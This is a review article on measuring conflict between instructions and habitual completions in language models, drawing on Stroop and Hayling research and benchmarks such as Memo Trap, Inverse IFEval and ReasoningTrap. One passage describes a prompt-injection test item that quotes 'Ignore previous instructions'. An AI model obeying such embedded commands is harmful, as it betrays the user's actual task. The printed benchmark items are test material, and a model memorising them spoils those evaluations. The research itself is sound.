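# Measuring conflict between instructions and habitual completions in language models with methods from cognitive control research

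## Interference tasks and the habits of language models

An interference task is a test in which people must give one response while long practice favours another. Psychologists use these tasks to study cognitive control, the processes that let a person or system follow a current goal or instruction despite a stronger competing habit. Researchers now give similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and they also have strong habits.

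Memo Trap is a set of 936 short prompts that Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu entered in a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). One prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The instructed answer is "heavy", but the habitual response is "fonder", which completes the proverb. A habitual response, which psychologists call prepotent, is the one that training or practice makes most likely when no instruction opposes it. Crowd workers who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with the intended answer every time, yet in most model families, larger models did worse on the set than smaller ones.

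### The Stroop task

Psychologists have studied this kind of conflict for about ninety years, mostly with words and colours. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, literate adults read the word easily but hesitate before naming the ink colour. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, traces the idea to James McKeen Cattell, who reported in 1886 that people take longer to name colours and objects than to read the corresponding words. Cattell argued that readers have linked words to their names so often that the process "has become automatic", whereas naming a colour takes voluntary effort.

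Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, combined word and colour in one stimulus. His sheets held 100 colour words in five inks (red, blue, green, brown and purple), and no word appeared in the colour it named. In the first experiment, 70 undergraduates read the words aloud and ignored the ink. They needed 43.3 seconds, against 41.0 for the same words in black, a difference that Stroop considered unreliable. In the second experiment, 100 students named the colours. They needed 63.3 seconds for solid squares of colour and 110.3 for the inks of conflicting words, an increase of 74 percent. Conflicting words therefore slowed colour naming far more than conflicting colours slowed reading. When MacLeod repeated the second experiment with 40 people in 1986, he got 59.8 and 102.3 seconds.

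Stroop attributed the asymmetry to training. People usually respond to a printed word by reading it, but they may respond to a colour by admiring it, reaching for it, avoiding it or occasionally naming it. In his third experiment, 32 students practised naming the ink colours of conflicting words for eight days, and their time for a sheet of 50 fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. A general improvement in colour naming accounted for less than a quarter of that gain. The practice also temporarily slowed reading. The time the students needed to read words in conflicting inks rose from 19.4 to 34.8 seconds, then fell to 22.0 seconds a day later.

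Later work has qualified this account without overturning it. MacLeod reviewed some 400 studies and found that neither the greater speed of reading nor its automaticity explains all the reliable findings. He favoured theories in which people process word and colour in parallel. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2025) recounts that computer models of the task commonly represent the effect of practice as stronger connections for reading than for colour naming.

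### Congruent, incongruent and neutral trials

Modern versions of the task show one item at a time and mix three types of trial. The habit agrees with the instructed answer in a congruent trial ("red" in red ink) and opposes it in an incongruent trial ("red" in blue ink). In a neutral trial it does neither, and the item might be a coloured square, a row of Xs or a word unrelated to colour. MacLeod points out that Stroop never used congruent items, although textbook accounts often credit him with all three types. The first true colour-word version of congruent items dates from 1966.

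The difference in performance between congruent and incongruent trials is the congruency effect. It has two parts, and only a neutral trial can separate them. Interference is the cost of an incongruent trial measured against a neutral one, and facilitation is the benefit of a congruent trial measured against the same neutral one. With T for response time,

T(incongruent) − T(congruent) = [T(incongruent) − T(neutral)] + [T(neutral) − T(congruent)].

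The first bracket is interference and the second is facilitation. In people, interference is usually much larger than facilitation. MacLeod cites one experiment that found 72 milliseconds of interference and 16 milliseconds of facilitation.

The measured sizes of interference and facilitation depend on the neutral item. In a 1972 experiment by Dalrymple-Alford, which MacLeod discusses, a baseline of unrelated words gave 131 milliseconds of interference and 63 of facilitation. Measured against a row of Xs, the interference grew by 65 milliseconds and the facilitation vanished, but their sum, the congruency effect, stayed at about 194 milliseconds. The baseline matters because any string of letters distracts a little. George Klein found in 1964 that unpronounceable syllables added 5 seconds to the time needed to name a card of colours, which was otherwise about 44 seconds. Common words such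 as "heart" and "friend" added 12 seconds, and the names of the other inks on the card added 37.5. A neutral item should therefore resemble the conflicting item in everything except the competing answer.

The flanker task, which dates from 1974, applies the same logic without colour words. People press one lever if the letter in a fixed position is an H or a K and the other if it is an S or a C, with other letters on either side. Neighbours assigned to the opposite lever slow the response more than neighbours assigned to the same lever, and responses speed up as the gaps between the letters widen. The competing response comes from a rule that participants learned a few minutes earlier, not from years of practice, and it intrudes because the letters are so close together. The flanker task therefore tests selective attention more than resistance to an old habit. In both tasks, earlier trials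 also affect later ones. In conflict adaptation, for example, the congruency effect is smaller after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one.

### The Hayling sentence completion test

The closest human parallel to the proverb about absence is a clinical test. Burgess and Shallice (1996), in *Response suppression, initiation and strategy following frontal lobe lesions*, gave 91 patients with brain lesions two sets of sentences missing the last word. The patients had to complete the first set with sensible endings and the second with words unconnected to the sentences. For example, "The captain stayed with the sinking…" would be completed with "ship" in the first part and something like "table" in the second. The published version of the test has 15 sentences in each part.

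Examiners record response times for both parts and errors for the second. Moore, Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates*, illustrate the scoring with the sentence "The dough was put in the hot…". "Oven" is a category A error because it completes the sentence sensibly. "Freezer" is a category B error because it is related to the expected word, and so is "bread" because it is related to the sentence. "Train" is correct. Examiners then convert times and errors to scales from 1 to 10, on which 6 marks the 50th percentile and 1 marks a result outside the normal range. A category A error is usually an intrusion error, a wrong answer that is the habitual response itself. Category B errors, which have no counterpart in most scoring of the Stroop task, occur when people avoid the obvious word but still give a related one.

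Patients with frontal lobe damage do badly on the test. Burgess and Shallice found that these patients were slower to finish sentences normally than patients with lesions elsewhere, and gave more related words when they should have given unrelated ones. A patient's result on the first part did not predict the result on the second. Cipolotti, Healy and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions*, compared 25 frontal patients with 28 healthy people. Healthy participants gave a median of 13 correct answers out of 15 in the second part and took a median of 14.5 seconds longer on it than on the first. Patients gave a median of 6 correct answers and took a median of 42 seconds longer. Five patients with damage on the right side of the frontal lobe did worst, with a median of 4 correct answers, though groups of that size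 support only a rough comparison.

Part of the patients' difficulty is that they lack a strategy. Healthy people often look around the room and name what they see, so that they have an unrelated word ready before the sentence ends. Burgess and Shallice's frontal patients gave fewer answers that showed this kind of strategy. Most of the patients with right-sided damage tested by Cipolotti and colleagues gave too few correct answers for a direct analysis of strategy, so the researchers inferred a similar weakness from the patients' many errors and long response times. A good score can therefore reflect preparation as much as suppression of the habitual word, and the same ambiguity applies when researchers give the test to a language model. Several published descriptions use "banana" as their example of a correct answer. A model trained on such papers could produce "banana" as a stock reply,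 which would be weak evidence that it had suppressed a habitual completion.

The Hayling and Stroop tests do not measure the same ability either. Moore and colleagues gave both to 66 stroke survivors and 70 healthy people, and found different patterns of impairment and little overlap in the brain connections involved. One likely reason is that the Stroop task shows the correct answer in the ink, whereas people must think of their own in the Hayling test. *Independence of Hot and Cold Executive Function Deficits in High-Functioning Adults*, however, describes the Hayling test as agreeing well with the Stroop task. Memo Trap falls between the two tests because a sentence suggests the competing answer, as in the Hayling test, but the prompt states the correct word.

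Response times are the main measure that does not carry over to language models. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* gave several models an Italian version of the Hayling test, scored only their errors, and compared these with norms for adults in their thirties. Error counts are a coarse measure with 15 sentences, and they are not very stable even in people, with a correlation of 0.52 between one sitting and the next. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words are a finer measure that can be used in place of response times.

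### Where a language model's habits come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. In *Transformers*, Wollowski (2024) uses the example "Thanks for all the", where the probability that "fish" comes next is written P(fish | Thanks for all the) and the bar means "given". To write a sentence, the program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

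The word that comes out shows only which candidate won. The probabilities also show by how much, and McKenzie and colleagues scored Memo Trap in this way. They took the probabilities of the two candidate endings and rescaled them to add up to one:

score for "heavy" = P(heavy | prompt) / [P(heavy | prompt) + P(fonder | prompt)].

If "heavy" had a probability of 0.02 and "fonder" had a probability of 0.08, the score would be 0.2 and the item would count as a failure, regardless of the probabilities of other words in the vocabulary.

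The first source of habit is pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large collection of text, mostly from the internet, and after each prediction they adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to make the token that came next a little more probable. In such text "Absence makes the heart grow" nearly always leads to "fonder", so the model learns to give that word a high probability. A model at this stage, trained only to predict text, is called a base model. Its habits also extend to words related to the expected one. *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (2022) tested eight models, among them BERT and GPT-2, on sentences with implausible endings. All eight gave a higher probability to an implausible word that was related to the expected ending than to one that was not. This is much like a category B error on the Hayling test, except that the models had not been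 told to avoid anything.

Instruction tuning, the second source, is further training on examples of instructions and good replies, often combined with human ratings of the model's answers. A base model may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions exist on the internet, whereas an instruction-tuned model answers it. Tuning gives instructions more influence on the output, but it also adds habits, some of which can work against an instruction. Another task from the same contest told models to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling. Larger models tended to correct the spelling, and performance fell more steeply with size in two series of models tuned on human judgements than in the other series.

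Base and instruction-tuned models can differ even when no habitual completion competes with the instruction. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had 15 models sort words into living and nonliving things, repeating each word three times with other words in between. In all seven base models, repetition strongly favoured the correct answer, however many words had intervened. In most instruction-tuned models the benefit was smaller and faded with distance, and in two of them repetition worked against the correct answer. Ren and Wang call the first pattern automatic and the second controlled, following the psychologists Shiffrin and Schneider (1977). These terms may be too strong, because when Ren and Wang replaced the model's earlier answers with dots but left the repeated words in place, the base models kept only about 15 percent of the benefit. Most of it therefore depended on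 having the earlier answer in the context. The experiment does show that a habit measured in a base model may not hold for the instruction-tuned version.

Either kind of model receives an instruction as more text. Chat systems mark it off with special tokens, but the model still computes the next word from the whole sequence, including those tokens. Adding "Write a quote that ends in the word heavy" changes the relevant probability from P(fonder | Absence makes the heart grow) to P(fonder | instruction, Absence makes the heart grow). If the instruction works, "fonder" becomes much less likely and "heavy" becomes the more likely of the two. McKenzie and colleagues describe this as a contest between the information pretraining has stored in the weights and the information in the prompt. Stroop's participants also received their instructions as words, but they could then keep them in mind as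 a goal. Experiments are needed to determine whether anything in a language model can be described as keeping a goal in mind.

### Inability and pull

A wrong answer to the proverb item has at least two possible explanations. The model may be unable to do what the prompt asks, or it may be able to do it but produce a stronger competing response instead. The first problem calls for a more capable model, and the second for a change in the balance between instruction and habit. An accuracy score alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but comparing the three types of trial partly can, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of results. The table gives these predictions for a model that must name the ink colour of words, and includes a third case in which the model has misunderstood the task as reading the words.

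| What the model does | Congruent trials | Neutral trials | Incongruent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot identify ink colours and guesses | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance, errors spread over all colours |
| Identifies ink colours but is open to pull from the word | High accuracy | High accuracy | Lower accuracy, errors mostly the word itself |
| Reads the word whatever the instruction | High accuracy | Fails | Near zero, errors always the word itself |

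Real results fit the second row fairly well. *CogBattery* (2026), a collection of cognitive tests with human scores for comparison, includes a written Stroop task. Language models' accuracy fell from 92.6 percent on congruent trials to 55.5 percent on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5. On incongruent trials, models answered with the word itself 37.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for people. These intrusion errors made up about 84 percent of the models' mistakes, far more than guessing among several colours would produce. The gap between models and people was much smaller for the largest models. These figures are averages over many models, so they could also arise if some models named every ink colour correctly and others read every word.

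The third row shows why congruent trials alone prove little. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) gave the task to models that accept images, with 10 congruent and 90 incongruent pictures. One of them, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, named the ink colour correctly in every congruent picture, but its results on the incongruent ones depended strongly on the wording of the question. A model that only read the words would also have scored perfectly on the congruent pictures, so the score does not establish that Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct could identify ink colours. In a neutral picture, such as a coloured word with no colour meaning, a model cannot get the answer by reading the word.

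A habitual completion can exert a pull even when the model answers correctly. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models a made-up glossary in which "doctor" means "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", and the habitual one is "hospital". The neutral version replaces "doctor" with "class" and keeps the same two candidate answers. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google, preferred "forest" in both versions, but "forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" with "class" in the glossary and about 3,000 times as probable with "doctor". An accuracy score would not show this difference, because both answers are correct. This item is extreme, but the preference for the correct answer fell on average in all 11 models that Wang tested, by an amount that corresponds to a factor of between 4 and 15.

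## Choosing which habit to set against the instruction

An interference test needs a habit strong enough to compete with the instruction. Stroop used reading, which his students had practised since childhood. Researchers have built tests for language models around at least five kinds of habit: reciting memorised strings, correcting mistakes in a text, giving symbols their usual meaning, following conventions learned in post-training (the later training that turns a base model into an assistant), and solving familiar problems by familiar methods. The choice matters because a model can fail some of these tests for reasons that have little to do with habit.

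The Inverse Scaling Prize, the public contest that produced Memo Trap, included tasks with memorised strings, corrections and redefined symbols. McKenzie and colleagues, who ran it, received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. They attributed the results on four of the winning tasks to a "strong prior", a tendency to rely on what the model learned in pretraining rather than on the prompt. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on all 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters (weights) and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest.

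The table shows PaLM's accuracy, in percent, on three of the strong-prior tasks and on a task about breaking a pattern. Each item offers two answers, so guessing would give about 50 percent. The last column gives the largest model's score when the prompt also included one solved item.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, one solved item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
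| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 57.8 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 69.1 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 24.4 |

Across all 11 tasks, PaLM's performance got worse with size on four, got worse and then better on six, and improved throughout on one.

### Memorised strings

Accuracy on Memo Trap, the proverb task, fell with every increase in model size in most of the contest's model families. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

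PaLM's scores fell and then partly recovered as the models got larger. Wei and colleagues call this curve U-shaped, but the largest model still did worse than the smallest and worse than guessing. They suggest that each contest task contains an easier "distractor task", which for Memo Trap is to repeat the famous quote. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models begin to ignore it. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

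The smallest PaLM model's score of 54.6 percent does fit their account, because it is close to chance. It is not evidence that small models resist habits better, since a model that has never learned the proverb has no habit to resist. A curve of accuracy against size therefore reflects both how the habit grows and how the ability to follow instructions grows. To separate the two, a researcher would need to know each model's prior strength, which is how strongly it prefers "fonder" when the prompt contains no opposing instruction.

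Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) included a simple check of this kind in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They gave Memo Trap to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, let it write freely, and searched its answers for either ending. Without the instruction, the model gave the memorised ending every time, so the habit was present on every item. With the instruction, it gave the memorised ending on 67.1 percent of items and the instructed one on 29.7 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with PaLM's, because PaLM had to choose between two endings.

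Researchers do not appear to have published Memo Trap scores for the leading models of 2026, and older results are a poor guide to how these models would perform. Even in 2022, including one solved item in the prompt raised the largest PaLM model's score from 40.2 to 57.8 percent, and written-out reasoning raised it further.

Proverbs are practical because the habitual answer is usually a single known word, so the researcher can measure its probability directly. However, one Memo Trap item asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". No well-known quote fits, so a model might reasonably write "fonder" first and end with "heavy" later. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding a full stop to both candidate answers, as in their printed example. One part of Memo Trap also uses harmful memorised text, including racist Jim Crow laws,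 and safety training could give a chatbot a second habit on those items.

### Copying and correcting

Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly. One prompt shows two ordinary sentences, each followed by an exact copy, and then the sentence "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt ends partway through the copy of that sentence, after "follow". The model must choose between "prios", as instructed, and "priors", which corrects the mistake. Other items change a word in a famous quotation or turn a singular into a plural.

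Small models do well on this task, with the smallest PaLM model scoring 92.6 percent, probably because copying from the prompt is itself an easy and strong habit. The task therefore sets two habits against each other, one of which favours the instructed answer. A model could ignore "Repeat the input" and still do well by continuing the pattern in the examples, so a high score is weak evidence that it acted on the instruction.

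A low score is also ambiguous. The two example sentences contain no mistakes, so they do not show whether the user wants exact copying or correction. When Wei and colleagues added a solved example that kept the odd wording, the largest model's accuracy rose from 82.7 to 98.4 percent, so some of the earlier errors may have come from doubt about the task.

The task is useful for interference research because each item has an obvious congruent version, the same sentence with the correct spelling, in which copying and correcting produce the same word. The comparison still needs care, because a misspelt word usually takes more tokens than the correct one, which can lower its probability whatever the instruction.

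### Fixed meanings of symbols

In Redefine, the prompt gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and asks a question about it. For example, it redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The instructed answer is 4 and the habitual one is 3. In every model family in the contest, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and PaLM's accuracy fell with each increase in model size, from 71.5 to 44.1 percent.

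Some of this decline may come from models' growing ability. In an example item from Wei and colleagues, the model must treat numbers as text, without calculating, and give the first digit of "998+109". The instructed answer is 9, the first character, but the habitual answer is 1, the first digit of the sum, 1,107. A model that cannot add these numbers has no reliable competing answer and may get the item right by reading the first digit it finds. As models learn arithmetic, the competing answer becomes available and the item becomes harder.

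The decline disappeared when the prompt included one solved item, and PaLM's scores stayed between 64.8 and 69.1 percent at all four sizes. The largest model's difficulty was therefore at least partly in identifying the task. Redefinition also works with ordinary words, as in Wang's made-up glossary where "doctor" means "forest", and such items need not involve calculation.

Two other contest winners resemble habit tests but suit the purpose less well. In Prompt Injection, the model is instructed to capitalise sentences without obeying any commands in them, and is then given a sentence that begins "Ignore previous instructions". The correct output starts by copying "Ignore". This output competes mainly with another instruction rather than a habit, so a model that follows instructions readily may do worse.

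In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must complete a sequence of six symbols that alternates between A and B "but ending unexpectedly". After "A, B, A, B, A" the instructed answer is another A. The habit comes from the pattern in the prompt, somewhat as the competing response in the flanker task comes from a rule learned minutes earlier. PaLM almost never gave the right answer at any size, so its scores can't be used to measure whether one condition is harder than another. McKenzie and colleagues concede that "unexpectedly" is vague, although the human checkers all agreed on the answer.

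### Conventions learned in post-training

Post-training gives models habits of presentation and helpfulness, such as using lists, commenting code and answering questions correctly. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 requests that go against such habits, half in English and half in Chinese. It is named after IFEval, an earlier set of 541 ordinary instructions that a program can check.

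Zhang and colleagues listed the conventions in instruction-tuning examples and then reversed them. Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced many more in the same style, and experts reviewed the results. Other language models graded the answers. In the first version, their grades matched scores verified by human experts 88 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 98 percent by choosing a separate grading model for each type of request and giving each one more detailed instructions.

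OpenAI's o3-high had the best English score, 75.7 percent. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 54.2 percent in its "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and 40.3 percent in the version that answers directly. The table breaks down these two English scores by type of request, but its item counts cover both languages.

| Type of request | Items | Habit it opposes | With thinking | Without thinking |
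|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Choosing one of the options offered | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Writing without mistakes | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | 198 | Explaining code | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Using lists and paragraphs | 57.9 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answering correctly | 58.4 | 21.9 |
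| Instructional induction | 154 | Applying the usual method to a problem | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Carrying out the first instruction | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Stating known facts | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Thinking helped most with deliberate mistakes and unusual formats, but the thinking version did worse on three types, and much worse on question correction. A single score for "overcoming habits" hides these differences, and the eight types may not measure the same ability.

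Some items produce clear intrusion errors. One prompt contained five easy questions and told the model to answer only one of them correctly. Doubao-1.6-Thinking, a ByteDance model, answered all five correctly. The habitual response here is obviously to answer every question correctly, and the model clearly knew enough to answer four of them wrongly.

Other failures seem to come from the difficulty of the task rather than from habit. One item requires exactly three sentences on traffic lights, with one typing error in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Claude 4 Opus abandoned the habit of correct spelling but miscounted, putting four misspellings in the last sentence. In another item, it had to add the letter b to the end of every word in a description of China's Grand Canal. It did so for most words but wrote "unifytb" for "unify". A benchmark score counts both these slips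 and Doubao's five correct answers as failures.

An interference researcher would therefore pair each item with a congruent one, an equally difficult request that the habit supports. Without this pairing, a low score may reflect the difficulty of the request rather than the strength of the habit. Zhang and colleagues compare the models' rankings on their test and on IFEval, and the direct version of Qwen3-235B falls from fifth place to fifteenth in that comparison. But the two tests contain different tasks, so the comparison cannot show how much the opposing habit contributed to any particular failure.

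When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and kept the best, four of five models approached or passed 90 percent, so these models could answer most questions acceptably at least occasionally. This would be expected if a habit usually overrode the instruction, but a model that often miscounts would also sometimes count correctly.

*Inverse IFEval* also includes items where it is unclear what the user wants. In question correction, no option is right, and the model should point this out although the prompt does not ask it to. One question describes a cup that weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. The empty cup must weigh 75 grams, but the options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude 4 Opus worked out 75, noted that this was not an option, and chose 45. The answer was poor, but the model may have been following the question's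 format too closely rather than ignoring an instruction.

Later work has come closer to separating habit from difficulty. In *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents, which write and change software with some autonomy. They observed what the agents did without certain rules, then identified the rules that opposed this default behaviour. Every model scored lower on the opposing rules than on the full set, by 5.81 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.9 percent overall and 78.6 percent on the opposing rules. The gap is modest, and the models are much newer than those in the Memo Trap results. The opposing rules may still be harder for other reasons, because they are not matched one by one with rules that agree with the default.

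*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses the same questions under two instructions. The standard instruction asks for the correct answer, and the non-standard one asks the model to depart from it. The failure rate counts only questions that the model answered correctly under the standard instruction:

failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions / questions answered correctly under the standard instruction.

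If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly under the standard instruction, and still gives the correct answer to 45 of those 60 under the non-standard instruction, its failure rate is 45/60, or 0.75. This measure excludes questions to which the model did not know the habitual answer. It does not establish that the model could follow the non-standard instruction, because an attempt to comply that produced an unrelated wrong answer would not count as a failure.

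### Familiar solution paths

A model may also have a habitual way of solving a problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ReasoningTrap, a set of 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one puzzle, the model must measure exactly 3 gallons of water with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. The answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug. The traditional puzzle has no jug of the right size, so the solver must pour water back and forth.

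The maths problems come from AIME, an American competition, and from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test set. Jang and colleagues had a language model write five variants of each of 220 problems, 1,100 in all. A second model and a human expert then removed variants that were contradictory, unsolvable or too close to the original, which left only 34 AIME problems and 50 MATH500 problems. The 80 puzzles cover just ten basic ideas, so they are less varied than you might expect from a set of that size.

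Jang and colleagues wanted to distinguish models that overlooked an altered condition from models that took it in and then ignored it. They asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the first 15 paragraphs of each answer with the question and the correct solution, and to judge whether the model had registered the condition. Their main measure uses only the answers that passed this check:

adjusted accuracy = correct answers that registered the condition / all answers that registered the condition.

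On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B registered the condition in 84.2 percent of its answers without thinking and in 96.3 percent with thinking. But with thinking it was less likely to act on the condition, and its adjusted accuracy fell from 74.3 to 38.3 percent. This resembles goal neglect, in which people fail to act on an instruction that they have understood and can repeat. The check for whether the model registered the condition is indirect, however, because it relies on similarity to a correct solution rather than a question about the condition. The pattern varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's adjusted accuracy fell from 80.0 to 65.9 percent with thinking, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 70 percent either way.

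Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which the reasoning goes wrong:

- In interpretation overload, the model keeps reinterpreting a simple condition. One puzzle concerns a pair of permanently infertile rabbits. A reasoning model treated them as temporarily infertile and went on to the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to a famous problem about breeding rabbits.
- In input distrust, the model decides that the question contains a mistake. A prompt stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known task with discs and pegs. The model took this for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
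- In partial instruction attention, the model acts on only some of the conditions, usually the last or the most prominent.

They also measured how much of the reasoning followed the original problem's solution, by calculating whether the text of each paragraph was more similar to that solution or to the solution of the altered problem. Accuracy changed little until about 40 percent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. A model can apparently spend part of its reasoning on the familiar method and still solve the altered problem.

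ReasoningTrap has a partial version of the congruent twin that *Inverse IFEval* lacks, because Jang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B on the original maths problems. With thinking, it solved 72.8 percent of the original AIME problems and 29.6 percent of the altered ones, and 85.5 percent of the original MATH500 problems and 30.6 percent of the altered ones. The altered problems do not seem to be harder in themselves, because when the researchers cut off the model's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, it solved 51.5 percent of the altered AIME problems and 28.7 percent of the originals. That reversal is good evidence for a habit that takes hold during long reasoning, at least in this model. By contrast, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5 to 38.5 percent with more reasoning effort.

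Mistakes in the answer key weaken these results. One altered problem is to find all real numbers x, other than 1, for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The printed answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct. Another is to find the least value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1. No least value exists, because b can always be a little closer to 1, yet the key lists one. A model that answered both problems correctly would be marked wrong. With only 84 maths problems, a few such errors could change the scores noticeably.

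Riddles allow a cleaner comparison. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because three days have passed. The habitual answer is right for the original and wrong for the altered version, so each pair works much like a congruent and an incongruent trial.

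The nine models in the experiment, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered without extended reasoning. They solved 84.9 percent of the original riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones, and every model did worse on the altered set. A hundred adults did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5 percent of them and 50.5 percent of the originals, so the altered riddles were not too difficult or obscure. In 90.8 percent of the models' errors on the altered riddles, the model had answered as if there were a trick.

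Fascendini and colleagues also measured the habit separately. They gave each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that had memorised a riddle more thoroughly were more likely to solve it (odds ratio 1.43) and less likely to solve its altered version (odds ratio 0.76). Difficulty alone would not explain why memorisation helped with the original but hurt with the altered version. The riddles show that a familiar form can mislead a model, but they test instruction following only indirectly, because they contain no explicit instruction that opposes the habit and the question "How is this possible?" tends to invite a clever answer.

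### Criteria for choosing

A habit is useful for this research if its strength can be measured in the model under test. The simplest method is to give the model the same item without the opposing instruction, as Lou and colleagues did with Memo Trap. This also works for looser habits. *ReFormBench* (2026), which tests whether models can correct the format of their answers, uses each model's unconstrained answer to a question to identify the formatting habits that an instruction should oppose. Measuring each model separately is important because training differs. A model that never uses bullet points will obey an instruction to avoid them, but its obedience is not evidence of control over habits. At the other extreme, if the habit wins on every item, the test cannot detect anything that strengthens or weakens the habit.

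The instructed answer should also be easy when no habit competes with it. Ending a sentence with a given word is easy for most current models. Placing an exact number of spelling mistakes in each sentence may not be, and solving a new maths problem whose answer key needs checking is not. The researcher can test this by giving the same kind of instruction with material that has no habitual answer. If the model still fails, the item belongs in a test of ability.

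Finally, it must be clear that the user wants the instruction followed. A model that corrects a spelling mistake or looks for the trick in a riddle may be making a sensible guess about the user's purpose. One puzzle in ReasoningTrap has 12 identical coins and a question about which is heavier, so the question conflicts with the stated facts. The proverb items are easy to make clearer. "Complete this sentence with the word 'heavy' instead of its usual ending" leaves much less room for a reasonable answer of "fonder" than a request for a quote does.

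With that change, proverbs and other fixed phrases meet all three conditions better than the alternatives, though they cover only a narrow kind of habit. Memo Trap has been public since the contest, so a newer model's training data may include "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" and the explanation of why that is the correct answer. Researchers who use proverbs should therefore write new items and check the strength of each habit before adding the instruction.

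## Building matched congruent, neutral and incongruent prompts

A new set of proverb items can measure interference only if each conflicting prompt is matched with prompts that lack the conflict but are otherwise the same. Suppose a model is less likely to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" than to end "It rained and the streets were" with "wet". The proverb may be the cause, but the two prompts also differ in their grammar, their answers and how well each answer fits. Experiments on people have the same problem. Parris, Hasshim and colleagues (2021) state in *The loci of Stroop effects* that a baseline should differ from the critical trial only in the component under test, and they review many Stroop experiments that break this rule.

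### How experimenters isolate the conflict

On Stroop's sheets, each colour word appeared equally often in the other four inks, and no word or ink came twice in succession. Half of the participants took the tests in one order and half in the reverse order, which balanced the effects of practice and fatigue. Words and inks came from the same five colours, so every colour was sometimes the right answer and sometimes the competing one. This overlap matters because, as Klein found in 1964, colour words slow people more when they are possible answers in the task.

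Congruent trials add a problem that Stroop's sheets did not have. Each word has only one matching colour but several conflicting ones, so an experimenter who wants equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials has to repeat the matching pairs. People may then answer faster simply because they have learned that the word "blue" usually comes in blue ink. Lorentz, McKibben and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling Genuine Semantic Stroop Effects in Reading from Contingency Effects*, measured how much this learning contributes. They used nine colours, and showed "blue" eight times in blue and once in each of the other eight. They showed a neutral word, "blow", in the same colours the same number of times. The table gives the mean response times of 24 students.

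| Trial | Pairing of word and colour | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent colour word | Frequent | 660 |
| Neutral word | Frequent | 699 |
| Neutral word | Rare | 764 |
| Incongruent colour word | Rare | 810 |

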